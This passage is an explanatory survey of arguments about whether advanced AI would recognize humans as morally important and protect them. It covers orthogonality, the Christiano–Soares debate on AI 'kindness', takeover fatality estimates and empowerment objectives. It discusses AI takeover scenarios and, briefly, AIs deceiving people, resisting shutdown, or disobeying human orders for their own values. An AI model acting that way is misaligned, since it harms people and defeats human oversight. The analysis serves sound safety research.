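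An AI that was unsure whether humans matter morally could still give them some weight. Chalmers suggests that if there were a one-in-a-thousand chance that a zombie matters as much as a chicken, it would be reasonable to save a thousand zombies over one chicken. By the same reasoning, an AI that saw a one-in-a-thousand chance that humans matter as much as some being it was sure about would treat 8 billion humans as equivalent to 8 million such beings.

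That would still give humans considerable weight, but the same arithmetic applies to other uncertain cases. Earth has roughly 20 quadrillion ants. If the mind gave each ant the same chance, ants together would count 2.5 million times as much as humanity. To avoid this result, it would have to judge that ants are less likely to feel anything, or that they feel less.

### Whether experience has to feel good or bad

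Philosophers also disagree about which kind of experience matters. Chalmers imagines beings he calls philosophical Vulcans, who are conscious and have goals such as advancing science but never feel pleasure or pain. Singer's criterion would exclude them. Chalmers thinks that killing one to save an hour's drive would be monstrous, and that their lives matter about as much as human lives.

Chalmers supports this by asking about people whose feelings are real but very faint. If they matter as much as anyone else, it would be strange if the tiny step from faint feelings to none made an enormous moral difference. If they matter only a little, then people with a narrow emotional range count for less than excitable people, which he also finds monstrous.

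Declan Smithies objects that the view that all conscious beings count morally includes too many beings. He imagines a blob on the ocean floor that occasionally has an experience of brightness and nothing else. Nothing seems to make its life better or worse. Chalmers is unsure about the blob but suggests that conscious thought, which Vulcans have and the blob lacks, might give a being full moral status.

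Ordinary humans count morally whether the criterion is consciousness or the capacity to suffer. The difference matters more for AI systems, because Chalmers thinks developers may build ones that consciously perceive and think before they build any that can suffer. Such systems would count under his consciousness criterion but not under one based on suffering, and their claims could compete with those of humans.

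### The case for agents that feel nothing

A mind that couldn't detect sentience could still detect goals, so it would help humans if having goals were enough to count morally. In *A Framework for Agency Utilitarianism*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Pumo argues that it is. Pumo bases moral value on choice, with or without feeling, and counts any system that selects its own path as choosing.

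Supporters of this view imagine separating a person's goals from her experience. If she lost all experience but kept her goals, she would still pursue them and might try to get her experience back. If she kept some experience but lost everything she valued and every tendency to choose, it's hard to say she would still exist. They conclude that concern for her is concern for her as an agent.

Supporters of the view that preferences can matter morally without feelings also point out that people often respect someone's preferences even when ignoring them would make that person feel better. A woman who wants to paint a great picture doesn't usually want a machine that makes her falsely believe she has painted one. A friend who helps her paint is responding to what she wants rather than to how she will feel. Supporters ask why the same wish wouldn't matter if the painter had no feelings.

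Critics answer that the first example is appealing because of what the woman wants. Many people would help her regain experience because they value it themselves, but they would feel no duty to help an unfeeling machine that wanted only paperclips. The painting example shows that feelings aren't the only thing that matters, but a being may still need some experience for its wishes to matter. Chalmers leans toward that view. He thinks that desires without pleasure or pain matter in a conscious being, but he doesn't have the same intuition about a zombie's desires.

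Others object that people who gave moral weight to unfeeling agents could soon lose power to them, since software can multiply and improve quickly. This is a reason to be cautious about granting such agents rights, but it doesn't show that they lack moral status.

Philosophical support for this position is growing, though it remains a minority view. Kammerer, in *Ethics without sentience*, argues that if the mind is purely physical, consciousness probably has no special moral importance. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* takes the more common position that minimal agency is not enough for moral status.

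The forum argument also has to account for very simple agents. Pumo asks whether repeatedly beating a chess program is equivalent to torture if the program's goal is to win. Pumo answers that agents benefit from having more choices, and that these choices must be measured across all agents together. Someone could separate a human's cells and give each one a box containing everything it could use, but no number of boxed cells would have the choices open to one human. A machine whose goal is to turn the universe into paperclips would count against the total, because its success would end everyone else's choices.

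Pumo's framework places a person above any number of separate cells, but it also favors smarter beings over people. In an emergency, Pumo would save the more intelligent of two beings, other things being equal, because that being opens up more possibilities for everyone. Being easy to copy lowers a being's priority, so a person who can't be restored might come before an AI with many backups. The essay's introduction calls the framework extremely speculative, and a mind that adopted only part of it could reach very different conclusions about humans.

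### Beings that might outrank humans

Most philosophers hold that nothing has higher moral standing than a human. Schwitzgebel's *Superhuman Moral Standing* describes three ways something might. An AI that accepted any of them could recognize every human as a moral patient and still rank humans below some other beings.

Suppose a flood leaves only enough power for either a hospital ward with 40 patients or a data center running one sentient AI, and whoever loses power will die. The AI might have far more of something that already matters in humans, such as happiness. If it could enjoy 100 times as much as a person, a utilitarian who simply added up future happiness would save the AI.

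Schwitzgebel notes that people don't rank one another this way. Someone who feels intense joy and sorrow, or who is especially rational, doesn't deserve more consideration than someone calmer or less rational. Full moral status may require only that a being have enough of the relevant capacity. The AI would then count as one individual, so the 40 patients would come first.

But defenders of such a threshold have to explain why having more of such an important capacity makes no difference above it. Those who reject it seem to imply that more intelligent people have a stronger right not to be killed. Schwitzgebel adds that an AI might be so far above the threshold that it differed from humans in kind. Even if it had the same status as humans, it might have more to lose, which is the reason some utilitarians give for saving a human before a mouse.

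The AI might also have a capacity that no human can imagine. Sea turtles can presumably feel pleasure and pain but can't think about ethical norms, and humans can do both. The unimagined capacity could set the AI above humans as moral thought is supposed to set humans above turtles. Schwitzgebel admits he can describe this possibility only abstractly. Someone who thinks a single property confers moral status can reject the possibility, but someone who accepts several such properties has no clear reason to think humans have them all. People also couldn't check an AI's claim to have such a capacity.

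The remaining possibility is that nobody could count the AI properly. If it split into 100 independent copies before the flood, a rule of one person, one vote would favor the data center, even if each copy had the same standing as a patient. If the copies planned to merge again the next day, it would be unclear whether to count them as 100, one, or something in between. The threshold doesn't help, because the problem arises even when everyone has equal status.

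In *New in Draft*, Schwitzgebel imagines an AI person creating a million duplicates the day before a census. Even if each AI could split only once a year, their number could grow a thousandfold in a decade. As one remedy, he considers making copying as slow and costly as having children, though the AIs might find this needlessly restrictive.

One reader of Schwitzgebel's essay on superhuman standing objected to ranking beings by their capacities at all. Some religious traditions hold that God gave all humans equal dignity, so nobody can grade it. Another reader argued that people would be entitled to resist a threatening AI whatever its standing, as they would if cows became brilliant inventors and plotted to take over. That may be right about self-defense, but the patients in the flood aren't defending themselves. Someone has to decide whether the power goes to them or to the data center,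 and a mind that ranked the AI higher would choose the data center.

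## Whether an AI that recognized humans would protect them

A mind could know which properties make a being count morally, see that every human has them, and still not care. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) calls the general idea the orthogonality thesis, which states that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal pursued for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and choosing means to an end. One of his examples is an AI that wants only to count the grains of sand on Boracay, in the Philippines. Such an AI might study people closely, because tourists disturb the sand, and learn that they feel pain and fear death. It would still have no reason to spare them unless doing so helped it count.

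The thesis has a few exceptions. A very simple system couldn't hold very complicated goals, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid wouldn't stay intelligent for long. The thesis also concerns which minds are possible, not which ones anyone is likely to build. Bostrom notes that it gains support from the philosopher David Hume's view that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. But it doesn't depend on that view, because even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, a strong enough desire to count sand could override them.

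People sometimes reconsider their goals, so a more intelligent mind might do so more often. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) explains why reconsidering its goals might not change them. Suppose an AI that wants to make as many paperclips as possible wonders whether it should preserve ecosystems instead. It can compare the two goals only by how many paperclips each would lead to. Keeping its present goal will usually lead to more, so it keeps that goal. Häggström describes an exception in which a stronger AI threatens to destroy every paperclip unless the first AI takes up conservation, and offers it 10¹⁷ paperclips if it agrees. The first AI then changes its goal because doing so leads to more paperclips.

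*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls paperclip scenarios highly unrealistic because they assume an absolute separation between intelligence and values. That could be a good objection to the scenario as a forecast, but Bostrom's argument requires only that such a mind be possible. Present AI also provides some evidence for the separation. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung points out that developers can use reinforcement learning to train a system to excel at earning almost any reward, however pointless. Some game-playing programs have learned to move in circles forever because that earned points. Dung leaves open whether a system could learn every ability a superintelligence needs from such a simple reward.

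### The moral realist's reply

Moral realists believe that some moral truths are objective. If it is objectively wrong to kill people for paperclips, an AI that knows far more than people do might discover this much as it would discover a theorem. Häggström argues that the discovery would guarantee good behavior only if three claims were all true:

1. Objective moral truths exist (moral realism).
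2. Any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them (a form of moral cognitivism).
3. Any such agent that knows them will act on them (a form of moral internalism).

Philosophers dispute all three. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, 65 percent of specialists in the nature of morality accepted or leaned toward realism, and 41 percent accepted or leaned toward internalism. If the two views were independent, about 27 percent would hold both. Dung thinks realists are less likely than others to be internalists, so the real figure is probably lower.

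Dung's main objection is that even a strict form of internalism wouldn't protect anyone. A professor of ethics might give excellent moral advice and feel no urge to follow it. Strict internalists accept that such a person could exist, but they say the professor is only using moral words and isn't sincerely judging anything to be wrong. They could say the same of a superintelligence that announced that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, but describing the AI that way wouldn't make it any less dangerous.

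The philosopher Peter Railton makes a more practical case for expecting intelligent AIs to be moral. He suggests that learning to respond to a situation's moral features and learning to respond to its other features may depend on each other, and cites evidence about cognitive deficits in psychopaths. If so, developers might find it hard to build a very intelligent system with no moral sensitivity. Dung answers that being able to work out what is right is different from wanting to do it. This answer defends the orthogonality thesis, but Railton could still be right about the AIs that people are most likely to build.

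In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) also distinguishes recognizing a duty from obeying it, since people can break moral laws but not physical ones. She thinks humans and AIs would have a decent chance of agreeing about objective values, if any exist. But an AI that acted on those values would disobey human orders that conflicted with them, and she expects it to reject any rules that treated it as a mere tool.

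Objective morality might not favor humans either. Häggström recalls a possibility Bostrom raised in 2014, that pleasure is all that matters. An AI that acted on this would rearrange matter to produce the most pleasure per kilogram, and human bodies do that very inefficiently. As a compromise, Bostrom suggested leaving humans the Milky Way and converting the other hundred billion or so galaxies.

### How little kindness might be enough

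The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks people might survive under an AI with much weaker motives than these. In a 2023 debate with Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization, he disputed only the claim that an AI in control would care so little about humans that it would kill them all for a trivial gain. He still expected an AI takeover to have about a 50 percent chance of killing billions of people.

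Christiano used "kindness" to mean giving some weight to the wishes of any weak agents that exist, those with too little power to reward or threaten the mind deciding how to treat them. People are a little kind in this sense. They kill cows for food, but they wouldn't kill one for an arbitrarily small benefit. Christiano estimated that humanity would devote far more than a millionth of its resources to protecting the wishes of weak agents. He took Soares and his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky to be about 90 percent sure that an AI would devote less than a trillionth.

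Humans are the only highly intelligent minds observed so far, so Christiano found it strange to be confident that AIs would be a million times less kind than humans. One example is weak evidence, but he argued that it was not cherry-picked. People might ask whether AIs would enjoy art because humans happen to enjoy it, but any species about to build a powerful AI, even a cruel species, would ask whether the AI would spare it. Developers also train AIs to imitate people and reward them for seeming kind. Christiano conceded that training could remove kindness if it were a serious disadvantage for long enough.

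A tiny share of an advanced AI's resources could be enough to keep everyone alive. Earth receives about half a billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI could leave Earth's sunlight alone by giving up a billionth of the Sun's output. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that keeping people alive would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month and reduce the resources it could eventually reach by well under a billionth. A very weak motive to protect people might therefore prevent many of the deaths that this expansion would otherwise cause. Redwood Research doubts that such a weak motive would prevent many deaths from other causes, and Christiano expected some of the danger to come from conflict.

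Caring slightly about people doesn't always mean giving them a slight share, however. Suppose an AI spends a share h of its resources on people and the rest on its own projects, and gives people's welfare a tiny weight w. If each extra unit of resources is equally useful wherever it goes, the total value of the outcome to the AI is:

V = w × h + (1 − w) × (1 − h)

The best choice is then to spend nothing on people, because every unit does more good, by the AI's standards, elsewhere. But suppose that each *doubling* of the resources on either side adds the same amount of value:

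V = w × ln h + (1 − w) × ln(1 − h)

The best choice is now h = w, so a weight of one trillionth gives people one trillionth of the resources. Christiano's hope is more plausible if the AI's goals resemble the second formula. The first few resources make the most difference to people, since food and air matter more than anything they could get from a second galaxy. We don't know whether an AI's own projects would also bring it less and less value as they grew.

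Competition could also eliminate weak motives to protect humans. If many AIs competed for resources, those that spent nothing on humans might grow slightly faster and build more successors like themselves. Intelligent AIs might agree to stop this wasteful competition, but they would have to do so before those that helped humans had died out.

### Many ways to satisfy a wish

Soares granted that people might well have an enjoyable future if an AI devoted a trillionth of its resources to their wishes in precisely the right way. He renamed the trait Christiano called "kindness" to "pseudokindness", because he thought the original word implied more than Christiano's definition included. "Weak agent", "preference" and "satisfy" can each mean many things, and Soares thought most combinations of meanings would turn out badly for humans. For example, an AI might grant every wish anyone made, and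 only the people who wished most carefully would survive.

He also asked what such an AI would do with a baby. A baby wants milk and warmth but doesn't wish to grow up, because it doesn't know that it can. An AI that satisfied the baby's present wishes might keep it a baby forever. Parents avoid this by overriding some of a child's wishes for the sake of the person the child will become, but they also influence who that person is.

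Soares doubted that even humans were pseudokind. He guessed that people who met a young alien civilization would teach it the meaning of friendship rather than give it what it wanted. Christiano replied that most people would ask the aliens first, and would try something else if the aliens hated the proposed help. In his view, an AI could do the same without working out what humans would want after ideal reflection. It would only have to avoid outcomes that humans considered as bad as death, and ordinary ideas such as autonomy and self-determination would help with that.

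Asking people for their consent works well when they object to a plan as a whole. Soares was more worried about plans that people accept one step at a time. A person might approve a thousand small changes to their mind and become someone who would have horrified them at the start, and an AI that checked for consent at every step would find nothing wrong. Teenagers might also gladly commit themselves permanently to their current philosophy if they could.

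The exchange still made Soares a little more inclined to think that a badly aligned AI would alter existing humans in some direction it preferred instead of killing them. He said Christiano's argument plausibly supported a chance of at least 1 in 1,000 for this, though he hadn't settled on a number.

In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Soares and Yudkowsky give more examples of how an AI's caring could go wrong. An AI might count nearly all animals equally as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. It might hold humanity to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. Or it might preserve humans but edit them, much as people who love nature might remove the mosquitoes that kill children. Soares and Yudkowsky don't predict any of these outcomes. In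 *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they write that an AI is overwhelmingly more likely to kill everyone, although they don't claim complete certainty.

### Which wishes are a person's own

Another objection is that a person doesn't have a single set of wishes for an AI to respect. A smoker who is trying to quit wants a cigarette, says he wants to stop, and might say something different after talking with friends for an hour. After years of reflection he might want something else again, depending on how he reflected. An AI couldn't tell which of these he really wants just by watching him, since Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behavior alone can't reveal a person's goals. An AI that considered only momentary feelings might copy people's minds at their happiest instant and preserve the copies unchanged.

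Christiano's side can answer that most readings of a person agree about the worst outcomes. People who want to help fish may disagree about whether to give them pleasure, protect their natural habitat, or leave them alone, but they can all find something better than killing the fish. The smoker likewise wants to stay alive on nearly any reading. This is a good answer about survival, but it doesn't settle whether the AI should give him the cigarette. It also doesn't cover the AI that preserves happy instants, because that AI might not count losing the original people as killing them.

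Another worry is that a more advanced mind might abandon the concept of a wish altogether. Ancient people spent a good deal on pleasing sky gods, and their descendants stopped, without becoming any harsher, because they no longer believed the gods existed. An AI might likewise stop believing that there is such a thing as "what humans want." But this comparison assumes that human wishes are as unreal as sky gods, and wishes help predict behavior. A smoker's wish to live, for example, correctly predicts that he will run out of a burning house. An AI would therefore have a reason to keep the concept, though not necessarily to care about human wishes.

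Soares thought the main disagreement was over the ordinary human way of caring about others' wishes. Christiano seemed to regard it as a simple idea that many minds might reach, while Soares saw it as one particular result of human history. Yudkowsky had listed about ten features of that history that made people kind, such as their need to trade favors and their use of empathy to understand one another. Christiano replied that a long list made kindness look less peculiar to humans, because other minds would have their own assortment of causes. He thought such arguments could lower the chance of a kind AI to about 50 percent or somewhat less, but called a figure near zero "a joke".

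Christiano's argument is strong against anyone who is nearly certain that AIs won't care at all, but his own estimate is based on little evidence beyond the single human case. Kindness also requires more than a simple concept. Every capable mind could arrive at the concept of "what this agent wants", as the natural abstraction hypothesis would suggest, and most of those minds might use it only to predict or outmaneuver others.

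The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Being nicer than Clippy*, describes a version of kindness that avoids some of these difficulties. ("Clippy" is a nickname for the AI that wants paperclips.) He describes niceness as responding directly to the preferences of others, so the aliens' wish not to die is itself a reason not to kill them. Niceness also includes respect for boundaries. Carlsmith imagines a group of peaceful, law-abiding people who spend all their money on paperclips and store them in their own backyards. Their neighbors may think this is a waste, but being nice includes not taking over the backyards.

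An AI that respected boundaries could leave people's bodies, homes and families alone without first deciding what each person most wanted. Soares's baby would then grow up because the AI left it with its parents. The AI would still need to know where the boundaries were, and humans constantly argue about that, for example over taxes and children's rights. Carlsmith doesn't claim that many other minds would settle on the same boundaries.

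### Curiosity and trade

An AI that didn't care what humans want might still keep them around because they were interesting. Elon Musk argued in 2023 that an AI that wanted to understand the universe would be unlikely to destroy humans, because they are an interesting part of it. *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, also from Soares and Yudkowsky's supplement, answers that an AI might learn about the world without feeling curious, just as chess programs win without determination. Even if it did value interesting things, it could probably make something more interesting than humans out of the same matter.

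An AI could also harm humans because it finds them interesting, just as biologists dissect mice that fascinate them. An AI that valued people as part of its history could scan their brains, keep the scans and let the people die. In the most plausible story of human survival that Soares and Yudkowsky know of, an AI stores records of humanity and later sells a copy to distant aliens, who run the digital people for their own purposes.

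Curiosity would protect people best if the AI wanted to see how they live when undisturbed, as a field researcher wants to watch wild chimpanzees. But the AI would then have a reason not to help them. A researcher studying how a disease spreads among chimpanzees, for example, would spoil the study by curing them.

Trade can protect a weaker party without any interest or kindness from the stronger one. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* describes wolves that leave young baboons alone, apparently because the adult baboons help the wolves find rodents. Humans could wipe out bees but protect them because they pollinate crops. A farmer can protect bees without thinking that they matter morally or even have goals.

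If people protect pollinators only because crops need them, a machine that pollinated crops more cheaply would end that protection. Similarly, *But why would the AI kill us?* points out that horses lost their economic uses, and that those that remain are kept because some people enjoy having them around. Humans could trade with an AI while it needed their labor, factories or permission, but once they became weak agents they would have little left to offer.

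A bargain made early might last longer. Bostrom notes that an agent that needs others to trust its promises could make keeping them one of its final goals and let others verify the change. Humans would have to demand this while the AI still needed something from them, and they would need a reliable way to inspect its goals.

Sekatskaya proposes a social contract in which AIs receive rights, including protection from changes to their minds without consent, and respect human autonomy in return. To explain why a powerful AI might keep its side of the contract, she imagines a pill that would make people stop caring about babies. Anyone who cares about babies would refuse it, even for a reward. An AI that cared about humans could likewise decide not to delete that concern. The reasoning is sound, but Häggström's AI keeps its paperclip goal for the same reason, so the argument explains only how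 an AI that already cares about humans could go on caring.

### Human concepts before human motives

Carlsmith gives a more specific reason for hope about AIs that learn from human writing. In a 2025 reply to Soares and Yudkowsky's book, he pointed out that current AIs learn what people mean by "honesty" and "harmlessness" very early in their training. Developers who want an AI to value honesty can therefore work with a concept it already has. Evolution couldn't have made early humans want to spread their genes as such, because they had no concept of a gene.

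Carlsmith accepts that an AI can understand honesty without being motivated by it. He argues only that having the concept early makes it more likely to shape the AI's motives. He also points out that fairly basic training methods have produced AIs that behave well in many situations they didn't meet in training. When AIs have deceived people or resisted being shut down, they have mostly done so for reasons people can follow, such as finishing a task. Carlsmith thinks pessimists who treat bad behavior as evidence should count good behavior as evidence too.

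Soares and Yudkowsky reply in their supplement that an AI that acts nicely 95 percent of the time isn't necessarily 95 percent nice. Its values may produce good behavior only while its options are limited. They imagine an AI that has every human value except a preference for novelty, and so makes the same perfect day repeat forever. They consider this outcome unlikely, but use it to illustrate how an AI could share nearly all human values and still create a future that few people would want.

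Carlsmith accepts that a world shaped by an extremely powerful AI with slightly wrong goals could be worthless to humans, and he thinks AIs trained by current methods may well have strange motives. He therefore asks only that developers build AIs that follow instructions and reliably refuse certain actions, such as seizing power. An AI might do this without thinking as humans do, just as a program can sort photographs accurately without seeing them as people do. Even so, he considers it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with alien motives to refuse power.

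Evidence from existing models is mixed. Most rank human welfare or reducing suffering first when researchers ask them about their priorities, but those priorities differ noticeably even among closely related models that share the concept of a human.

### Objectives that preserve other agents' options

Some researchers hope to avoid the problem of working out what people want. They would have an AI keep other agents' options open and let those agents decide what to do with them. One way to measure options is empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed in 2005. In a fully predictable world, an agent's empowerment is:

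E = log₂ N

N is the number of different situations that the agent could bring about within a set number of steps. Someone who can reach only one situation has an empowerment of zero, and each doubling of N adds one bit. An AI could try to maximize the total for all the agents it detects:

U = Σ dᵢ × log₂ Nᵢ

Here dᵢ is 1 if the AI's detector classifies thing i as an agent, and 0 otherwise. The AI only has to make sure that the smoker can either smoke or not, so it doesn't need to determine whether he really wants a cigarette.

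Suppose an AI controls the lock on a woman's apartment door. The building also has robotic vacuum cleaners, which can get to more of the hallway when she isn't in it. This table gives the number of places that each can reach:

| | Door unlocked | Door locked |
|---|---|---|
| The woman | 16 places (4 bits) | 1 place (0 bits) |
| Each vacuum cleaner | 4 places (2 bits) | 8 places (3 bits) |

If the detector counts only the woman, unlocking the door scores 4 and locking it scores 0, so the AI leaves it unlocked. If the detector also counts five vacuum cleaners, unlocking scores 4 + 5 × 2 = 14 and locking scores 5 × 3 = 15, so the AI locks her in. If the detector misses her, a single vacuum cleaner is enough for the AI to lock her in.

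The formula also gives the woman zero bits whether she is locked in or dead. Counting what she can do inside the apartment would fix that, but enough vacuum cleaners would still outweigh her, and an AI could raise its score by building more of them.

More options aren't always better for the person who has them, either. A parent who puts a gate at the top of the stairs takes an option away from a toddler. The AI would have a reason to open the gate, unless it looked far enough ahead to see how many options the child would lose after a serious fall.

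The detector that counts vacuum cleaners isn't necessarily faulty, because vacuum cleaners are agents in the broad sense. A narrower detector could count only beings that can suffer, but designers can't tell from behavior which beings those are. They could instead tell the AI to count only humans. The door would then stay unlocked, but the AI would be protecting the woman because its designers had named her species, not because it had recognized her as an agent.
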